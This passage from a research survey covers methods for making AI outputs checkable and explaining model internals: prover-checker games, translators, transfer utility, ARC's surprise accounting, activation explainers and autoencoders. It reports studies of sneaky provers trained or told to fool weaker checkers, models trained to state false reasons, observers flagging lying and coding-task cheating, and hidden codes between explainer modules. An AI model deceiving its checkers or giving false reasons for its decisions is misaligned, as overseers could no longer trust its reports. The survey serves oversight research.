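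Kirchner and colleagues also removed correctness from the prover's reward, leaving only the checker's score, and stopped each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the checker on the resulting solutions generally delayed the next collapse in accuracy. But in the pilot study, people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not improve significantly from one round to the next.

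The full game guards against this by rewarding the helpful prover only when its answer is correct, which requires known answers. Many of the problems where people most want help from a more capable model don't have them. The correctness test also covers only the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer earns full reward if the checker gives it a high score.

Tests without training show a milder version of the problem. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told to defend wrong ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about the deception, accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the checker was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.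 The paper warns that these rates don't cover every strategy a prover might adopt, and nobody trained Sonnet against Haiku. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers could readily beat a checker that hadn't yet been trained against them, because their own training let them search for its errors.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee propose avoiding the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for the checker. Freezing the solver protects its accuracy, as in post hoc explanation, but the translator sees only the solver's text, not its internals.

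The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky one must argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee no longer require the solver to be correct in their definition of completeness, so the checker only has to accept the translation when the solver's answer is right. They prove that, under this definition, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the answer and the checker judges perfectly. But the proof allows the checker to be a perfect classifier, so it doesn't address how much a weak checker can learn.

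They tested the idea on grade-school problems, using Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, as solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as checker. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator's score of 56.9% was close to guaranteed, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Any program that copied this answer below an unrelated paragraph would score 57.0%. The score therefore doesn't by itself show that the translator removes the loss in accuracy of nearly 35 percentage points.

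"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. For the other methods, this is called fidelity. The translator may still justify the answer with steps the solver never took, and the solver's own text may not reflect its computation either.

Kim and Lee have little evidence on the main question, whether the translations are easier to check. They ran no human study, but they report that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the checker in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

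One of the paper's examples suggests that shorter solutions aren't always better. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and correctly answered 168. After eight rounds, it calculated 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. At the same stage, the sneaky translator went through the same steps but answered 126. A hurried reader could easily find the wrong solution more convincing, because its answer is the last number calculated. This is only one example, but it shows how a reward based on final answers and a checker's score can allow a missing step.

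The 22.3% for the ordinary game is also a poor estimate of the tax. In that version, the prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning separately first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of the gap. They also changed the original method in several ways and stopped the ordinary game after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately before writing, then have people judge both kinds of solution.

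Even so, dividing the work is sensible, and Kirchner and colleagues had suggested it themselves. They also saw a safety reason for it, because pressuring a model to make its working look good could teach it to hide its intentions. With a translator, the original working remains available for inspection.

### Reasoning traces that weaker models can finish

Many language models now write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and developers often train them only on whether the answer is correct. If this training makes solutions less legible, as it did in 2024, the most accurate models might write the least useful traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for this pattern in 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models solving competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems.

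They gave the first part of a trace to a weaker model, asked it to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer parts. A trace's "transfer utility" is the weaker model's average accuracy across these lengths. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, and controlling for the length of the traces barely changed it. The abstract concludes that the highest-performing models rank lowest, but the full ranking is more mixed:

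| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |

Two of the five most accurate models are among the three most useful to weaker models. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The correlation of −0.39 presumably comes from treating each model's results on each data set as a separate point.

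Neither number measures a legibility tax, because the 12 models differ in size, training data, training method and style, and any of these could affect both accuracy and transfer utility. For example, OpenAI's two models write short traces, and longer traces tend to help weaker models more. To measure a legibility tax, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a reward for legibility, keeping everything else the same.

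Transfer utility does seem relevant to checking. When a weak model flagged incorrect traces in mathematics, its flags were more often right if the traces came from models with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for deliberately inserted errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length, probably because a weak checker can't verify facts it doesn't know. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people, and they caution that training a model for higher transfer utility might not make its traces easier to check.

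### Training for a handover

Two other teams did train models for something close to transfer utility. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model write solutions jointly with a frozen weaker one. At regular points, a coin toss decided which model wrote next. The stronger model learned from the joint solutions that reached the right answer, so it had to write in a way that the weaker model could continue.

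At first, the stronger model repeated each calculation in special brackets, a notation the weaker model didn't use. Within 20 updates, the share of solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero. West and colleagues report that the stronger model's accuracy stayed above the weaker model's, but this doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. The stronger model started at 39% and the weaker one at 24%, so the stronger model could have lost more than a third of its accuracy and still stayed above 24%.

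In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without the extra reward, which is the comparison needed to measure the tax. They cut each of the larger model's solutions at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the first part to a smaller model to finish. The larger model received a reward of 1 if the smaller one reached the right answer, and 0.1 for getting the right answer itself.

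| Model and test | Trained for correctness only | Trained for handover |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school mathematics | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate-level science | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The Qwen model lost no accuracy and may have gained some from the extra reward, while the Llama model lost five points. The Qwen model's score on competition mathematics fell to 74.0% when it trained with a small Llama model instead of a small Qwen one. But when a majority vote over 64 attempts decided the Llama model's answer to each problem, training for handover raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 63.4%.

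So a reward for helping a weaker model doesn't always reduce accuracy. But finishing a solution is easier to reward safely than judging one, because the smaller model's answer is either right or wrong and the larger model earns no reward for persuading it of something false. The training included no sneaky prover, and Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to check the solutions. The larger model could also have earned the reward by stating the answer in the first part of the solution.

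## Training the explainer without changing the predictor

An explainer can learn from a predictor without changing it if no gradient from the explanation loss reaches the predictor's parameters θ. The explainer can start training after the predictor is finished, like the translator that rewrites a frozen solver's solutions or the bridges that link a sparse model to a finished dense one. It can also train alongside the predictor, adapting as the predictor changes. Either way, the predictor is exactly as accurate as it would have been without an explainer.

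The designer loses any guarantee that the explainer can express a good explanation. In the earlier parabola example, an explainer limited to straight lines still has an explanation loss of 0.0889 however long it trains.

### ARC's conjecture about the cost of explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, thinks a search could find good explanations while a model trains, if people don't need to be able to read them. One of its examples is a model that predicts what a camera will show. It might predict a smiling face because it also predicts that a person will be there, or that someone will tamper with the camera. A useful explanation has to distinguish these two reasons.

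The argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from three premises:

1. Researchers can define explanations precisely enough for a program to score them. Finding one is then a search problem, like training the model.
2. An explanation has no more parameters than the model. For GPT-3, that would allow up to 175 billion parameters to explain why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together.
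3. When a training step changes the model slightly, an equally small change brings the explanation up to date.

Given the first two, a random search would find the explanation at least as quickly as it found the model. The third extends this to training by small random changes, and ARC thinks gradient descent would probably work too.

But ARC itself rejects the second premise because of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid turn on or off depending on their neighbours. The rules fit in about 200 bits, yet the explanation for some regularity on the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which can take more bits to describe than the rules do.

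To repair the argument, ARC also counts the compute used to run the model. For example, gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid and fit in a 3 × 3 block. A random block matches a given glider shape with probability 1/512, so a random grid of a million cells contains about 2,000 matches, ignoring the cells around each block. If a search simulates as many random cells as the model does, gliders will appear about as often in the search as in the model. A specific pattern of 250 cells would almost never arise by chance, so it would almost never affect anything.

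The conjecture is therefore that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. ARC calls this plausible and says it knows of no clear counterexample, but it has no proof. If the conjecture is false, ARC suspects there might be no efficient way to tell real safety from tampering, even with perfectly labelled examples to learn from.

### Scoring an explanation that nobody can read

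No person could read an explanation with 175 billion parameters. ARC intends such explanations for programs, which could use them to flag an output that didn't arise for the usual reasons. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to score them:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, and lower is better. The worked example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and leaves 256 · log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25. The full explanation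 is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true. Stating this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

For a neural network, ARC would train the explanation alongside the model, using gradient descent to minimise total surprise. ARC expects to need the whole training process because the explanation must account for how training shaped the model, including any hidden backdoor.

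### Objections to the conjecture

Some regularities that a network learns have no deeper explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does. But if an explanation can take such regularities as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, which is the behavior we need to explain.

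If the search has to look for what underlies every regularity, it may use far more computation than the model did. A model could predict that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search rewarded for finding the connection would have to rediscover gravity, and the bound on its computation would no longer hold.

Some true statements may not have a short explanation. For example, mathematicians widely believe the Hadamard conjecture, about grids of +1s and −1s, but nobody has found a simple reason why it should hold. The search for an explanation also has to start when training starts, so it may not work for developers who build on a model they trained earlier.

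ARC has since changed its plan in response to some of these problems. It now wants to explain everything that follows from the network's own computation and to take only simple facts about the training data as given. "The model always behaves well in tests" wouldn't count as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The new plan makes it clearer what an explanation must cover, but it is more ambitious, and ARC can't yet carry it out for trained networks in general, even on purely computational tasks.

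### Fine-tuning language models to describe a fixed model

Explainers that write readable text already exist, though nobody claims they explain everything. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a target model fixed and fine-tuned copies of it, as well as other models, to answer questions about the target.

The first task was to describe features, which are directions in a model's activation space. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC" might stand for city names. The team inserted each feature into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word and trained the explainer to produce a description taken from a public database. They then tested it on new features and on whole activations, which it had not seen in training.

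The target is Llama-3.1-8B, and both columns of scores are out of 100. The first rates how closely descriptions match the database. The second measures how well descriptions of whole activations predict where in a text similar activations occur.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
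| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

In the other two tasks, the explainer had to predict how an intervention would affect the target, Qwen3-8B. The first intervention replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to say whether and how the answer would change. Qwen's explanations of itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B's explanations of Qwen. The second intervention removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen scored 83.4% on this task and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% on the first task and 8.9% on the second.

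Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains itself better than other models can explain it, even larger ones, and they call this privileged access. But Llama-3-8B explained the target as well as the target did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations. Part of the larger model's disadvantage also came from translating between two sets of activations. When the translation layer wasn't trained in advance, the larger model scored 12.6 instead of 33.8 on whole activations.

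The intervention tasks are the better test of faithfulness because their correct answers come from experiments. The feature descriptions come from another automated tool and can be wrong. Li and colleagues recommend checking both kinds of explanation with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Training such an explainer can take little compute. The one in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which answers free-form questions about a model's activations, took 10 GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers from such an explainer were too generic to check.

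### A frozen target and two modules that train together

Predictive concept decoders need no labels for most of their training. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) froze a Llama model and trained an encoder and a decoder together. At each position in a text, the encoder reduces the model's activations to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder receives only these concepts and must predict the text that follows. The bottleneck is in the explainer, so the Llama model loses no accuracy.

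The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as marital status. They tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of this training. With enough encoder training, the decoder was as accurate as one that could read the full activations. The concepts also became easier to interpret with more training, but this levelled off after about 100 million tokens.

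Leakage can still occur. In one example, the prompt described a user with "male-pattern genetic predispositions". The relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name was in the prompt. The decoder may have used them as a signal for "male", but a person who saw only the concepts' descriptions could easily be misled.

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of concepts with free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser to turn an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor to turn the text back into an activation. Both learn to minimise

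‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The target model stays fixed. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

The explanations can reveal something real about the target model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from the edited text and used it to adjust the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half of the time.

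But nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. The team kept it readable by first training both modules on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four released autoencoders. They found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet another model could use the same explanations to answer multiple-choice questions about the text with 79% to 86% accuracy. (A true claim about the target's unspoken thoughts would also count as unsupported, so these error rates may be somewhat too high.)

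When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A false detail can help the reconstructor. For example, if a text gives a musician's real name, an explanation with the wrong name still conveys that the text is about a name.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess and its expected squared error are the same as without the explanation. Lek and colleagues' alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, so that ruling out directions helps. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept most of the gain in usefulness.

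More training can also make an explainer worse at some tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that scores on some tests, such as identifying a book's historical period, fell after the first 100 of 500 training steps while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the explanations more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

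### Observers that share the assistant's weights

Training an explainer that has its own weights can't change the predictor. If the two share weights, training the explainer also changes the predictor unless something prevents it.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do, and is rewarded when its answers match the assistant's actual behaviour. Between updates to the observer, the method trains the assistant to keep producing its original outputs.

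In five tests of problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776, and a more capable outside model that read the transcripts scored 0.828. Two other models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The team takes these lower scores as evidence of privileged access, but both models also did worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so the training may have suited them badly.

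The assistant kept its capabilities, but every other monitoring method worked better on it, on average, than on the original. This side effect is welcome, though it also means that training can change a model even when its outputs are held steady.

### True and false reasons for the same decisions

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's stated reasons can differ from its behaviour. The team fine-tuned 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, each following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten input fields. Some models learned to give the true reason for each decision, some a false reason based on unrelated fields, and the rest no reason. They kept only models that made the right decision more than 95% of the time.

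An AI agent then saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. It sometimes received extra information, either the model's stated reason or the output of an interpretability tool. These are its accuracies:

| Extra information | No reasons taught | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
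| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

True reasons were more useful than any tool. False reasons seem to have misled the agent, which mentioned the irrelevant fields more often than chance. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field affected a decision, helped in all three cases. Most other tools made little difference, apparently because they detected which fields were present rather than which ones mattered.

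The models are small and their rules artificial, but the false-reason models show that a model can be trained to give explanations that don't match its behaviour. Rewarding a model for what its explanation shows can change the explanation without changing the behaviour.

### Which risks remain when the predictor is frozen

A frozen predictor can't change to make its explanations rate better, so the explainer's training can't affect tests of the predictor's behaviour and internals. If the bank changes one field in an application and the network's score stays the same, the network can't have learned to pass that test during the explainer's training. With joint training, the bank would have to rule that out.

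Freezing the predictor doesn't prevent hidden codes, though, because two modules of the explainer can still develop one. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed codes in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. With a reconstructor that hadn't trained alongside the verbaliser, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Swapping in an independent module can therefore expose a code here too, as it did for selected inputs.

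A frozen explainer can also become outdated if the predictor trains further. In Dingeto's experiments, probes (simple linear models that read information from activations) fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, and a simple realignment restored the probes. Light fine-tuning seems to do less damage. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained on one model reconstruct the activations of its lightly fine-tuned descendants almost as well as its own.

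Often the activations don't contain the information an explainer needs in a usable form, and then only changing the predictor will help. Dingeto changed the predictor by training a small language model together with linear heads that had to read chosen content from its activations, such as whether certain words were present. With 64 words, the AUC of newly trained probes rose from about 0.8 to at least 0.97, while the model's loss rose by 0.010, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20.

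This is also joint training, so it carries the same risks. In one version with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", since most words are absent from most texts. Newly trained probes showed that the content had become no easier to read.
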